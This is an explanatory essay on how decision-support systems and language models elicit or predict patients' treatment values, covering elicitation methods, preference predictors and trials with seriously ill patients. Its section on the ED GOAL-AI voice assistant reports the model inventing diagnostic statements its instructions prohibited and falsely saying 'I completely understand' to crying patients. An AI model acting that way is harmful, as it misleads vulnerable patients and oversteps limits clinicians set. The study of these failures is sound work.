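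Part of the explanation may be response shift, a change in the standards or values that people use to judge their own lives. Suppose a man rates his life at 3 out of 10 in the first month after he is paralysed and at 7 two years later, though his physical condition hasn't changed. He may have recalibrated the scale, so that 7 now means "good, given the paralysis". He may care less about sport and more about friends. Or he may have redefined independence, from doing everything himself to deciding who helps him and when.

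If healthy people merely predict badly what life with paralysis would be like, a newly paralysed patient could learn a lot from people who have lived with it for years. But if his priorities will change, better information won't settle whether he should plan around his present priorities or his future ones. Some adaptation is also a response to bad conditions. A man who can't get a ramp may stop wanting to go out, and a system that accepted his contentment without asking about the reason would leave him without a ramp.

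The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about. In *Whose Preferences?*, Paul discusses a Mrs Black, who doesn't want life-prolonging treatment if she can no longer recognise her family. She then develops dementia and no longer recognises them, but she is content and wants to be treated. Paul argues that no higher-order preference settles the conflict between her earlier and later preferences, and that there is no "temporally neutral fact" about what she prefers. In *Expanding transformative experience*, Carel and Kidd (2019) argue that many such transformations are gradual. A system that asked patients what they value only once, at diagnosis, could therefore miss one.

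Other philosophers doubt that these experiences are so unknowable in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nomy Arpaly's view that the problem is poor imagination, made worse by an overconfidence that leads people to dismiss what others tell them. Sarah Moss adds that if half the people who go through something find it bearable, a patient can conclude that his own chance is 50% only if he knows he isn't unusual in some relevant way. These replies help the widower, who can visit a dialysis unit and talk to the people there, but they help Mrs Black less. Even if she had known exactly how content she would be, she might still have objected to living that way, and someone would still have to decide whether to follow her earlier wish.

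### What counts as getting it right

This makes it hard to define an accurate account of a patient's values. A developer could compare a system's account of the widower's values with what he says tomorrow, with his answer to a differently worded question, with the view he reaches after visiting a dialysis unit, or with what he thinks after a year of treatment. These may differ, so a claim of 90% accuracy means little unless the developer says which one the system was predicting. Researchers have no common standard because, as *Value Elicitation* points out, the fields that study people's values make very different assumptions about them.

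Slovic repeats the advice that designers of environmental surveys should work like architects, helping people build a defensible view, rather than like archaeologists, uncovering one that already exists. This goes a little too far for medicine. The evidence that people construct their preferences when asked comes mainly from close or unfamiliar choices, and hardly anyone with a broken hip needs help deciding whether they want it repaired. Asking patients what they value partly uncovers views they already hold and partly helps them form new ones, and the mix varies by question.

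A system could get a rough idea of which preferences a patient already holds by asking the important questions in two ways. If the widower turns down dialysis both when he hears how long people live with it and when he hears how many die, the system has probably found something he already holds. If his answer flips, he hasn't formed a view yet, and estimating his weights more finely would be false precision.

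### Record, help or argue

The least intrusive response is to record whatever the patient prefers now. This gives a system little room to impose its own priorities, and it is probably enough when the answer stays the same after the question is reworded or when the patient can easily reverse the choice. Its great weakness is that the question may have produced the preference. In *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, Daus (2025) raises a deeper objection to a proposed language model that would read a patient's emails and social media posts and predict what they would want once they could no longer decide. Daus argues that autonomy includes working out which of one's preferences are more valuable, and that facing death prompts people to do so. Patients who can no longer decide have already lost the chance to do this. The predictor is a greater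 danger to relatives, and to healthy people who never think about the question because they expect a machine to answer it.

A system could instead help the patient reach a considered preference. Timothy Quill's patient Diane, whose case Ben-Moshe discusses on the Blog of the APA, shows how this can go well. Diane had leukaemia and turned down treatment that offered a 25% chance of survival. Quill had seen her fight alcoholism and depression and expected her to change her mind. But after several meetings he came to agree that the decision was right for her.

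There may be no single considered preference for a patient to reach. Different questions, or the same questions in a different order, could lead her to different conclusions, each of which feels like her own. According to Slovic, the philosopher Douglas MacLean thinks this undermines the usual case for shared decision-making, because doctors are helping to create the preferences they claim to respect. MacLean advises doctors to do this consciously, with more back-and-forth than usual and without dominating the patient. Slovic hopes that a well-reasoned choice might also protect patients from regret, but decision aids made no difference to regret in the trials Cochrane pooled.

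The most ambitious response is to discuss with patients which values are worth having, as in the Emanuels' deliberative model. The best reason to do this is that some patients aspire to values they don't yet have, and an adviser who consults only their current values gives them little help. The main objection concerns authority. Ben-Moshe believes that doctors have special authority over health-related values, but finds it hard to say where those values come from. If they come from society, a bad society can turn medicine to its own ends. If they come from general morality, doctors are using their skills to serve values from outside medicine. Critics of the view that they come from medical practice reply that medicine may have no single defining purpose.

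A language model has an even weaker claim to such authority, because it does not belong to the profession. In Callard's account, parents and teachers "assist, rather than substitute for" the aspirant's own work. This suggests that a system might help the widower learn to accept care once he has said he wants to, but shouldn't choose that aspiration for him.

### Values that cannot be ranked

Sometimes a patient understands the options, has thought hard and still can't rank them. A singer with cancer of the larynx, for example, may be torn between surgery, which offers better survival, and radiation, which would preserve her voice. If the two were equally good for her, a slightly better chance of survival with surgery would tip her towards it. If that improvement makes no difference, the options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A program that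 gives each option a score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. It would treat her hesitation as uncertainty about how she weighs survival against her voice, and keep asking questions to narrow it.

The test isn't conclusive, since a singer who can't tell which option is better would react the same way. A system could ask whether more information or more time would help, and stop if she says no. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who thinks people should act as problem solvers instead of maximisers because some of their goals can't be measured on the same scale.

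The singer still has to choose. Callard describes Michael Bratman's suggestion that when several pursuits look equally valuable, committing to one can settle what a person ought to do afterwards. The singer might decide to go on being a singer, and from then on that commitment would count as a reason. The program would be wrong to conclude that she had valued her voice more all along. In one of Slovic's studies, people adjusted pairs of options until they were equal in value, and later tended to choose the one that was better on the more important feature. They seem to have been looking for a reason to choose, and a program could easily mistake that reason for the weight they give that feature.

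### Patients who want someone else to decide

Some patients don't want to make the decision themselves. They may trust their surgeon's judgement more than their own, or dread having to blame themselves if things go badly. Decision aids make people less likely to leave the decision to the clinician, which doesn't benefit those who wanted to. A wish to hand over the decision deserves the same respect as a wish about treatment, but it can be just as unsettled, so it is worth asking patients why they want to. A patient who is exhausted today may want to choose for himself next week, and one who thinks doctors expect obedience may be relieved to hear that they don't.

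Patients can leave a decision to their doctor and still say what matters to them. The widower, for example, can ask his kidney specialist to choose and still tell her about Portugal.

Handing the decision to software is riskier. If the patient tells a program to decide for him, it has to weigh survival against freedom, and it will use its default priorities wherever he hasn't stated his own. His treatment would then be guided by a fixed objective again, though at his request. The program would do better to ask whom he trusts to choose, give that person a summary he has checked, and let him take the decision back at any time.

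## Ways of learning a patient's values

People form some of their preferences while answering questions, so the way a system asks can affect which treatment it recommends. Some methods produce a description in the patient's own words, others produce numbers that a program can use directly in a score, and a few are designed to work without the patient's answers.

Researchers have built many of these methods into medical software. Fusiak, Sarpari and colleagues (2025), in *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models*, found 45 publications on tools that use a patient's preferences in an individual treatment decision, most often about cancer or diseases of the heart and circulation. One model helps doctors decide whether to remove part of the skull after a severe stroke, an operation that can save a patient's life but leave them badly disabled.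 It ranks the outcomes by how acceptable that patient would find them. Another tool lets people with multiple sclerosis weigh a drug's effectiveness against its safety and ease of use. Fusiak, Sarpari and colleagues conclude that including preferences can change which treatment ranks highest, but that developers have given little attention to the doctors and patients who would use their tools.

### Open questions

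The simplest method is to ask an open question, such as "What would you most hate to lose?", follow up on the reply, then summarise it and let the patient correct the summary. For the woman with the slow-growing tumour, surgery offers 10.0 expected years with a function score of 0.6, and surveillance offers 9.4 years with a score of 0.9. An open question might reveal that she looks after a small grandson and needs to be able to lift him, which a rating scale would miss unless its designers had thought to include it.

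But we can't tell from her answer how much lifting him matters compared with seven more months of life, so somebody has to interpret it. In interviews for *Designing Values Elicitation Technologies for Mental Health and Chronic Care Integration*, primary care doctors said they needed clear instructions for interpreting what they learn about a patient's values from such tools. Doctors and patients also wanted the tools to be short enough for an ordinary appointment. A language model can talk with the patient beforehand and turn the conversation into an estimate of w, the weight on length of life, but the model's own priorities could influence that estimate. Open questions also miss whatever patients think is medically irrelevant, like the woodshop that one man never mentioned.

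### Ratings

Rating methods ask patients to put numbers on a list of outcomes. Singh, Schooley and colleagues (2023), in *Patient preferences as human factors for health data recommender systems*, tested a phone app with 23 people who had come to an orthopaedic clinic with a new joint problem. Each divided 100 points among five outcomes:

- less long-term pain
- better function
- lower out-of-pocket costs
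- a shorter period of treatment and rehabilitation
- less discomfort during treatment

Most people put all their points on one to three of these. The task is quick, and a doctor can take in the resulting pie chart at a glance. The weakness is that patients have to make the comparisons in their heads. Someone who gives 60 points to long-term pain and 10 to cost hasn't said how much pain or how much money they have in mind.

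Swing weighting deals with this by asking about particular changes. Van Til, Peay and colleagues describe the steps in *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*. The patient considers a change from the worst to the best level of each outcome and ranks these changes by importance. She gives the most important change 100 points and rates the others against it. The woman with the tumour would compare an increase from 9.4 to 10.0 years with an increase in function score from 0.6 to 0.9.

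Suppose her true w is 0.8. Surveillance then suits her more than surgery, because its better function adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to her score, while surgery's extra seven months add only 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048. But she might well say that length of life matters four times as much to her as function, which seems to favor surgery. If the program asked her about the changes actually on offer, she would give function 100 points and length of life 80, and it would correctly recommend surveillance.

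### Gambles and trades

Health economists have two older methods for measuring how good a state of health is for someone, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health.

In the **standard gamble**, the patient chooses between living in that state for certain and taking a treatment that brings full health with probability p and immediate death with probability 1 − p. The interviewer varies p until the patient has no preference, and that p is the value of the state. If the woman would accept at most a 10% chance of death to be rid of the problems that surgery would leave her with, life with those problems has a value of 0.9.

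The **time trade-off** replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The interviewer asks whether she would prefer ten years in that state or a smaller number of years in full health, and changes the smaller number until she has no preference. If seven healthy years seem just as good to her as ten years after surgery, the value of that state is 7/10.

A program can multiply these values by her life expectancy under each option. If the time trade-off gives 0.7 for life after surgery and 0.9 for life under surveillance, surgery is worth 10.0 × 0.7 = 7.0 healthy years to her, and surveillance is worth 9.4 × 0.9 ≈ 8.5.

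The same woman has now valued the same state at 0.9 and 0.7, which can easily happen because each method also measures something else. The standard gamble also measures her attitude to risk. The lung cancer patients whom McNeil and colleagues interviewed were so averse to immediate death that they might have refused almost any gamble, and the method would then have rated their poor health as nearly perfect. The time trade-off similarly overrates the health of someone who won't give up a single month because she is determined to see a grandchild born.

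Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025), in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, asked 123 people to imagine having a severe progressive disease and to try five methods of choosing among three treatments. Besides the standard gamble, the time trade-off and dividing up 100 points, they tried best-worst scaling, in which people pick the most and least important item from small sets. The fifth was PAPRIKA, a patented method in which people choose between pairs of hypothetical treatments that differ in two features. Participants rated each method from 1 (don't agree at all) to 5 (fully agree):

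| Method | "I was able to express which type of treatment I prefer" | "I find this method too complex" | "Overall, I am satisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPRIKA | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Standard gamble | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Time trade-off | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Dividing 100 points | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Best-worst scaling | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The two easiest methods did worst on everything else. People seem willing to accept harder questions if the questions let them say more. But more than half of those who started the questionnaire never finished it, so the results may leave out people who found it too demanding. About 60% of those who finished had a university degree. The survey also measured how much people liked each method, which doesn't show whether the method got their values right.

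### Choices between invented treatments

In a discrete choice experiment, designers pick the features that matter, such as years of life and function, and combine different levels of them into hypothetical treatments. The patient repeatedly chooses between these treatments, and a statistical model estimates the feature weights that best explain the choices, so the patient never has to state the weights directly.

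Suppose the woman prefers 9.4 years with a function score of 0.9 to 10.0 years with a score of 0.6. Her w must then be below 5/6, or 0.83. The program next sets the same 9.4 years against 11 years with a score of 0.6, and this time she takes the longer life. Her w must be above 0.65:

1.1w + 0.6(1 − w) > 0.94w + 0.9(1 − w), which is the same as w > 0.3 / 0.46

Two choices have narrowed w to between 0.65 and 0.83 without her having to think about weights. According to *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool*, an online decision aid can do the calculation immediately and show her the result.

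Patients sometimes make contradictory choices, so the statistical model usually assumes that they are more likely to choose the option they value more, and that this likelihood rises with the difference in value. Estimating one person's weights this way takes many choices, and a sick person may tire of making them. The method also depends on a good list of features. If the list includes both "mobility" and "independence", the program may count the same loss twice. The method also treats an absolute refusal, such as a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood, as just a very large weight on avoiding it.

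There is little evidence about which method helps patients most. van Til and colleagues found 50 studies of methods that measure patients' preferences in numbers and use them to help with a decision, but only nine were randomised trials. The results were limited and mixed, and no method stood out. Most of the studies reported that patients found the exercise acceptable, though complexity was a problem. An earlier review they cite found that patients' choices fit their values better when they did an exercise than when they read about the options and were encouraged to think. This is a reason to use some structured method.

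### Choosing the next question

With a fixed questionnaire, all patients answer the same questions, including ones whose answers can't affect the result. Adaptive methods choose each question based on the patient's earlier answers. In the most common method in van Til's review, which is adaptive, patients rate and rank features, and the results are used to design the choices they see.

In the most general version, the program starts with a probability distribution over w, which says how likely each possible value is. When the patient answers a question, it updates the distribution by Bayes' rule:

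new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × probability of that answer if w is the true weight

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The program rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability rises for values of w that made the answer likely and falls for the others.

Before asking anything, the program can also work out how much a question is worth. It considers each possible answer, finds the treatment that would then have the highest expected score, and averages these scores according to how likely the answers are. Then it subtracts what it could achieve without asking:

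value of a question = average score of the best treatment after the answer − score of the best treatment now

Suppose the program has no information about the woman's priorities and treats every w between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average w is 0.5, which gives surgery an expected score of 0.80 and surveillance 0.92, so without asking her any questions the program would recommend surveillance.

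Asking whether w is above 1/2 cuts the range in half but is worth nothing, because the recommendation is surveillance either way. If she says yes, the average w rises to 0.75, and surveillance still wins by 0.93 to 0.90. If she says no, surveillance wins easily.

Suppose the program asks whether w is above 5/6, the point above which surgery is better than surveillance. There is a 1 in 6 chance that she says yes. Her average w would then be 11/12, which gives surgery a value of 0.967 and surveillance 0.937, so choosing surgery would gain 0.03. The expected gain from asking is therefore 1/6 × 0.03 = 0.005.

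| Question | Chance of yes | Recommendation after yes | Recommendation after no | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is w above 1/2? | 1/2 | Surveillance | Surveillance | 0 |
| Is w above 3/4? | 1/4 | Surgery | Surveillance | 0.00375 |
| Is w above 5/6? | 1/6 | Surgery | Surveillance | 0.005 |
| Is w above 9/10? | 1/10 | Surgery | Surveillance | 0.0042 |

No question about w could be worth more than 0.005. Even if the program learned her exact weight, this decision would depend only on whether it was above or below 5/6. In practice, the program would ask her about the seven extra months rather than about w.

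The figure is small because five out of six such patients should have surveillance anyway. For those who should have surgery, the gain of 0.03 is worth about four more months of life to someone with their priorities. A program should compare the value of a question with the trouble of answering it, and might reasonably stop asking questions when a patient is tired or in pain.

### When answers are unreliable

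The calculation so far assumes that the woman's answer is correct. Suppose instead that people give the right answer to the question about 5/6 only 80% of the time, perhaps because the wording sways them. If she says yes, the chance that her w really is above 5/6 is:

(0.8 × 1/6) / (0.8 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 5/6) = 0.44

Surveillance is still more likely to suit her. A mistaken operation would also be worse on average (a loss of 0.15) than a mistaken decision against one (0.03). The program should therefore recommend surveillance whatever she says, so the best question in the table now has no value. For a yes to justify surgery, people would have to answer correctly more than 96% of the time. That threshold is too strict, since they probably make most of their mistakes when w is close to 5/6 and a mistake does little harm. Still, an adviser who operated because of one answer would often be wrong.

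If an earlier conversation has already established that w is between 0.6 and 1, people need to answer the question about 5/6 correctly only about two-thirds of the time for it to be useful. But asking whether w is above 0.6 has no value by itself, because surveillance is the better choice after either answer. A program that looks only one question ahead would therefore never ask it. Doctors who ask broad questions before turning to the decision itself may be doing something sensible that a simple version of this method would miss.

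Even with better answers, the program would miss any outcome that isn't on its list, so it would never learn about the grandson. It would also treat a changed answer as noise, when the patient may be making up her mind.

### Assistance games

Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have built a general theory of AI on the same kind of uncertainty. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine starts with a probability distribution over possible objectives and learns from what the person says and does.

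This uncertainty gives the program a reason to ask before it acts and to accept correction. If the woman stops it from booking her operation, it should infer that it has probably overestimated w or missed something else she cares about. A program that was certain of its objective would learn nothing from being stopped, and would have no reason to let her stop it.

The theory works only as well as the machine's assumptions about how people behave. If the true objective is not among those the machine considers, it can become increasingly confident in a wrong one. The standard version also assumes that the person has a settled objective throughout, which many patients don't. A hospital program takes instructions from doctors, relatives and perhaps an insurer as well as from the patient, so its designers still have to decide whose objective it should learn.

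### Letting a language model ask

Language models make adaptive questioning much more practical, because nobody has to write the questions in advance. In 2023 Belinda Li and colleagues had language models interview people about tasks such as recommending articles. The answers were often more informative about what people wanted than instructions the people had written themselves. A year later Kunal Handa, Li and others used a Bayesian calculation to choose the most informative comparison and a language model to put it into everyday words. The combination worked better than either one alone.

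Stating the inferred values in words also helps, because a patient can't easily check a number. In an experiment outside medicine, *From Weights to Words* (2026) fits a model to a person's choices, then states in plain language its inferences about the three most important dimensions. The person affirms or removes each statement. A patient could remove "You would accept a lot of disability to live longer" far more easily than correct a w of 0.87.

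A good reason to keep the probabilities in a separate calculation is that language models tend to be more decisive than people, and a system that settles on an answer too early will also stop asking questions too early. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of each model's answers. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they could. Training them on a small number of human decisions made them more willing to express indecision, though they still did not fully match the human pattern. Choosing between strangers is a different task from interviewing one patient, and newer models may do better.

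### Predicting what patients want without asking

Some patients can't answer questions because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia. A surrogate, usually a relative, has to judge what they would have wanted. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes about 68% of the time. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very stressful.

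Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people of the same age, sex and so on. Critics objected that this would treat the patient as a member of a group. Brian Earp and colleagues answered with the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, the kind of predictor that Daus objects to. It would be a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records or interviews. Doctors and relatives would weigh its answer with everything else they knew. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to all the criticism of their proposal that they could find.

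#### How accurate could it be?

The evidence so far suggests that a predictor might match relatives' accuracy in predicting patients' preferences, but not that it would clearly exceed it. Earp and colleagues cite a prototype, built with somewhat different machine-learning methods, that was up to 70.6% accurate. Two of its developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier criticised the P4 proposal.

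Earp and colleagues put more hope in an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate them. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But if someone gives the same answer to 80% of the questions, a simulation with this score matches 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of her answers, which is no better than the surrogates' figure.

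*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports similar results for GPT-4, an older model, which predicted about 70% of simulated patients' choices in a discrete choice experiment. In a test that varied the number of sample answers, its accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off. It did better when the treatments differed more clearly, so it was probably weakest on the close decisions where help would be most useful. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that earlier work used patients with similar preferences, and that it remains unclear whether models can predict the choices of individuals whose preferences differ.

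All these figures need a baseline. If 70% of people would refuse a ventilator in some situation, a program that predicts refusal for everyone is right 70% of the time without using any information about individual patients.

Nobody can check a prediction with the patient it concerns, either. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest testing predictors on people who can still decide, by comparing the predictions with those people's answers to hypothetical cases. Yet they also say that a P4 shouldn't aim to predict what a patient would choose. If fear of needles would have made someone refuse an injection that fits everything else they value, the P4 should recommend the injection. A test based on people's stated choices would score that recommendation as a mistake.

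#### Sharadin's objections

Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, makes two technical objections. The first is that language models learn to predict the next piece of text, and being good at predicting one thing doesn't make a model good at predicting another. A climate model also makes predictions, but no amount of data would make it predict whether someone wants to be resuscitated. The second is that language models are very sensitive to wording, so a more polite or better punctuated question might produce a different decision about life support.

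The comparison with climate models goes too far, because text, unlike air pressure data, can express people's medical preferences. The point about wording is stronger. Earp and colleagues accept it, but reply that doctors' wording also sways relatives, and that developers can test many wordings and let users choose only from those that work well. A developer could also ask the model the same question in twenty ways and report how often the answer changed. If it changed often, the family should know that the model's prediction is unreliable.

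Sharadin's moral objection is that a system whose only goal is accurate prediction has an incentive to make people more predictable. Video platforms may already be making their viewers' tastes more predictable. The objection has little force for an unconscious patient, because no prediction can change what she used to want. It matters much more for a tool that people use over months or years while they are well.

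#### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026) makes a simpler argument in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's emails and messages contain evidence of what she would want, the family can read it and doesn't need a prediction. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing, just as the original predictor used other people's survey answers. The model may also write in the patient's style, which makes its guess sound like something she said.

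A hypothetical patient, Alice, has belonged for most of her life to a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and she has often repeated its teaching. She recently told a close friend that she is having doubts, but she still repeats the teaching to her family because she fears their judgement. A model trained on everything she wrote would probably follow the church's teaching, because it appears most often, rather than reflect her recent doubts.

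Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search Alice's messages and show the relevant ones word for word, both for and against treatment, with their dates and recipients. The family would see that her doubts were recent and that she voiced them in private. They might also see things she never meant them to see, including other people's secrets. Marchegiani concedes that this makes privacy a bigger problem than with a P4, and suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could look through the results first.

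This is a strong argument against a model that gives only a verdict. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could give reasons, for instance by citing an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. But this isn't enough, given Marchegiani's point about training. Once a model has absorbed thousands of messages, nobody can reliably trace an answer back to one of them, so the email it cites might not exist.

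But the dilemma leaves out evidence that means little piece by piece. A man may never have mentioned life support, yet hundreds of messages might show how he coped with losing his driving licence, how he spoke of his mother's nursing home and what he did when he was in pain. A system that only retrieves messages would have to pick a few of these, and a tired relative might not see the pattern. A combined system could first find the relevant messages, then offer a prediction alongside them. If it found none, it should make no prediction.

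#### Predictions for people who can still answer

Another objection is that people should simply write down their wishes in advance. Heidi Mertes, one of the critics, compares advance directives to a "simple hammer" that would do the job more efficiently. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* likewise argues that expressed wishes are a sounder basis for decisions than inferred ones. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of encouragement have not persuaded enough people to write directives. They also cite a summary of the research that found no evidence that advance care planning brings care closer to patients' goals.

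A promising compromise, credited to Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, is to use a P4 to draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. A wrong prediction would do little harm if the person read the draft carefully, and it might even help by giving them something specific to disagree with.

In 2025 Yang and colleagues reviewed 67 studies that used AI to measure or predict patients' values and preferences. According to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, the predictions often served clinicians or made services more efficient, and few of the studies helped patients understand their own preferences. The framework recommends that when a patient can speak, a predicted preference should lead to a question and never settle the decision.

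The P4 project itself has moved in this direction. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page from the Singapore medical school where several of the researchers work, describes a "patient co-pilot" that takes people through a series of scenarios. It learns how their priorities shift between situations, including how they weigh longevity, comfort, independence and being a burden on others. It then suggests choices in new situations, shows which values led to each suggestion and points out inconsistencies, which makes it much closer to the interpretive doctor than to a program that reads a patient's old emails.

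In an early prototype, participants and the system agreed 86.7% of the time. NUS Medicine does not give the number of participants or explain how it measured agreement, and 13 matches out of 15 would produce the same figure. If participants saw the system's suggestion before they answered, some may have gone along with it. The result is also not directly comparable with the 68% for surrogates, who usually had to guess without seeing the patient's answers to a set of scenarios. A fairer test would show a relative the same answers the system receives, then ask both to predict the patient's next choice before she makes it.

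## Conversational systems tried with patients

Most trials of these conversations with real people have been about care near the end of life. Advance care planning means discussing and recording what care a person would want if they could no longer decide. In a serious illness conversation, someone who already has a life-limiting illness discusses what they value and what they want treatment to achieve. Only 37% of seriously ill older adults have had one with their doctor, and it comes on average 33 days before death, according to figures cited in *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults* (Ouchi, Block and colleagues, 2025).

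AI research on advance care planning has mostly focused on identifying patients who might benefit from it, rather than on conversations with them. Arioz, Allsop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning*, reviewed 41 studies from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 39 tried to identify such patients, often by predicting who was likely to die soon. Only ten dealt with starting the discussion and eight with recording or sharing what patients said. Three of the 41 were randomised trials.

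### Scripted agents

After ten years of building animated health counsellors, Timothy Bickmore's laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston made one for people in their last year of life, according to Northeastern Global News' *Professor designs chatbot to help, comfort patients* (2017). A cartoon person on a tablet spoke, nodded and gestured, and the patient picked replies from a list. The team wrote pieces of dialogue by hand, and the program combined them to suit the time of day and the patient's needs, spiritual background and health, according to The Huntington News' *End-of-life chatbot aims to comfort terminally ill patients*. The system's six modules covered advance care planning, symptoms, exercise, meditation, spiritual needs and storytelling (NIH, *Conversational Agents to Improve Quality of Life in Palliative Care*).

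Bickmore said the agent kept within narrow limits so that it would never recommend anything dangerous (The Washington Times, 2017). As a result, patients could say only what the designers had anticipated.

After promising results with 44 patients, the team started a randomised trial comparing use of the tablet at home with usual care. The trial enrolled 367 people and finished in October 2022, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2016). Its main outcome was quality of life, and the grant description on Grantome lists advance care planning only among the secondary outcomes. The results do not seem to have been published, so the trial has not yet shown whether talking to the agent helped anyone plan.

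### A voice assistant in the emergency department

Bickmore later worked with Zhao, Yong and colleagues on *Designing AI Tools for Clinical Care Teams to Support Serious Illness Conversations* (2025), which focuses on emergency departments. About three-quarters of older adults visit one in their last six months of life. Doctors there spend about 16 minutes in direct contact with a patient, but a serious illness conversation that follows the standard guide often takes more than 20. Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) give these figures in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* as their reason for building ED GOAL-AI, a voice assistant that holds a five-minute version of the conversation.

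The patient talks to a tablet. One program turns the speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud, 10% slower than normal and with more patience for pauses. The model has seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This is small by current standards, and the team could run it locally, so that what patients said about dying did not have to go to an outside company. The researchers trained it further on 500 synthetic conversations, which they had generated from real transcripts and which clinical researchers had checked. It asks about five things:

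1. what a good day looks like for the patient
2. how the patient understands their medical problems
3. what matters most to them in future care
4. whether they have told the people closest to them what care they would accept if their health got worse
5. what would be most important if time became short

The model in ED GOAL-AI acknowledges each answer and can ask up to two follow-up questions if the answer is short or unclear. It is instructed to say nothing about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment and to refer medical questions to the clinicians. It makes no recommendations and asks everyone the same five questions whatever decision they face, so it is closer to a questionnaire than to the adaptive methods that pick the question most likely to change the recommendation.

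Rahman and colleagues tried it with 55 patients, whose average age was 74. Only 20 qualified because of a serious illness. The other 35 qualified by age, so the questions may have been less painful for many of them than for the people the tool is meant to help. The conversation took four and a half minutes on average, and 49 patients completed it. The system was acceptable to 46, although elsewhere the paper reports positive ratings of acceptability above 90%. It was rated completely respectful by 52 patients, and 36 gave it the top rating for ease of conversation.

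#### What went wrong

Four of the six unfinished conversations ended because of technical failures. In one, the model made up diagnostic statements, which its instructions prohibited, and the researchers stopped the session. Smit Desai, one of the senior researchers, called the response "not very nice" in Northeastern Global News' *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care* (2026). In two others, the model kept repeating a question, and in the fourth, the sound failed. The patient asked to stop one of the remaining two conversations, and medical care interrupted the other.

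All four failures came in the first 23 conversations. The researchers traced them to a fault in how the software stored earlier parts of the conversation, corrected it and saw no failures in the next 32. This suggests the correction worked, but 32 conversations without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The safety rule is also still only an instruction that the model usually follows, and the system that Rahman and colleagues describe has no separate check on a reply before the patient hears it. Bickmore's scripted agent could say only what someone had written, so it could not have invented a diagnosis.

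In several early conversations, seriously ill patients began to cry and the system answered with phrases like "I completely understand". Clinicians learn to avoid this and to say something like "I can only imagine", which recognises the feeling without claiming to have shared it. That claim is plainly false when software makes it. The researchers had included responses to distress in the model's training, but the wording still went wrong.

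#### Feeling heard

Patients also rated how well they felt heard and understood, from 1 to 5. Their doctors averaged 4.49 and ED GOAL-AI 4.25, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.129). The paper's abstract calls the ratings "comparable to clinicians", a stronger claim than the result supports. With so few patients, the ratings are consistent with anything from a tiny advantage for the system to an advantage of more than half a point for doctors. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a gap they would tolerate and then show that the true gap is very probably smaller.

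The two ratings don't measure quite the same thing. Patients rating a doctor may be thinking of years of appointments, some of them rushed, but they had only just finished the conversation with the tablet. Research staff were in the room to help with the technology, though they didn't guide the conversation, so nobody knows how many patients would have finished alone. Some patients may also have rated the system favorably out of politeness because its makers were present.

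### Why a comparison group matters

ED GOAL-AI is based on ED GOAL, an earlier programme in which nurses hold the conversation by video. A study without a control group made the earlier programme look better than it was. Patients' average score for engagement in planning rose from 2.78 to 3.31 on a five-point scale.

Ouchi and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 141 seriously ill patients. They asked how ready people were to talk to their doctor about care near the end of life:

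| | Before | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a nurse | 2.84 | 3.37 |
| Usual care | 2.87 | 3.32 |

Readiness rose almost as much in people who never had the conversation. A trip to the emergency department may be enough to make someone think about dying, and so may a researcher's phone call about it. Researchers who only compare the same people before and after they use a chatbot could mistake this rise for an effect of the software.

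The nurses' conversations did have a later effect on what patients' own clinicians recorded. After six months, these clinicians had documented patients' values and preferences in 31% of cases, against 13% with usual care. The nurses had put a note in the medical record, told the patient's regular doctors what the patient had said (with permission), and supplied a handout to encourage further discussion. Some of the benefit may have come from this follow-up, which a talking tablet does not do unless someone builds it in.

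### PreCare and what its designers learned from clinicians

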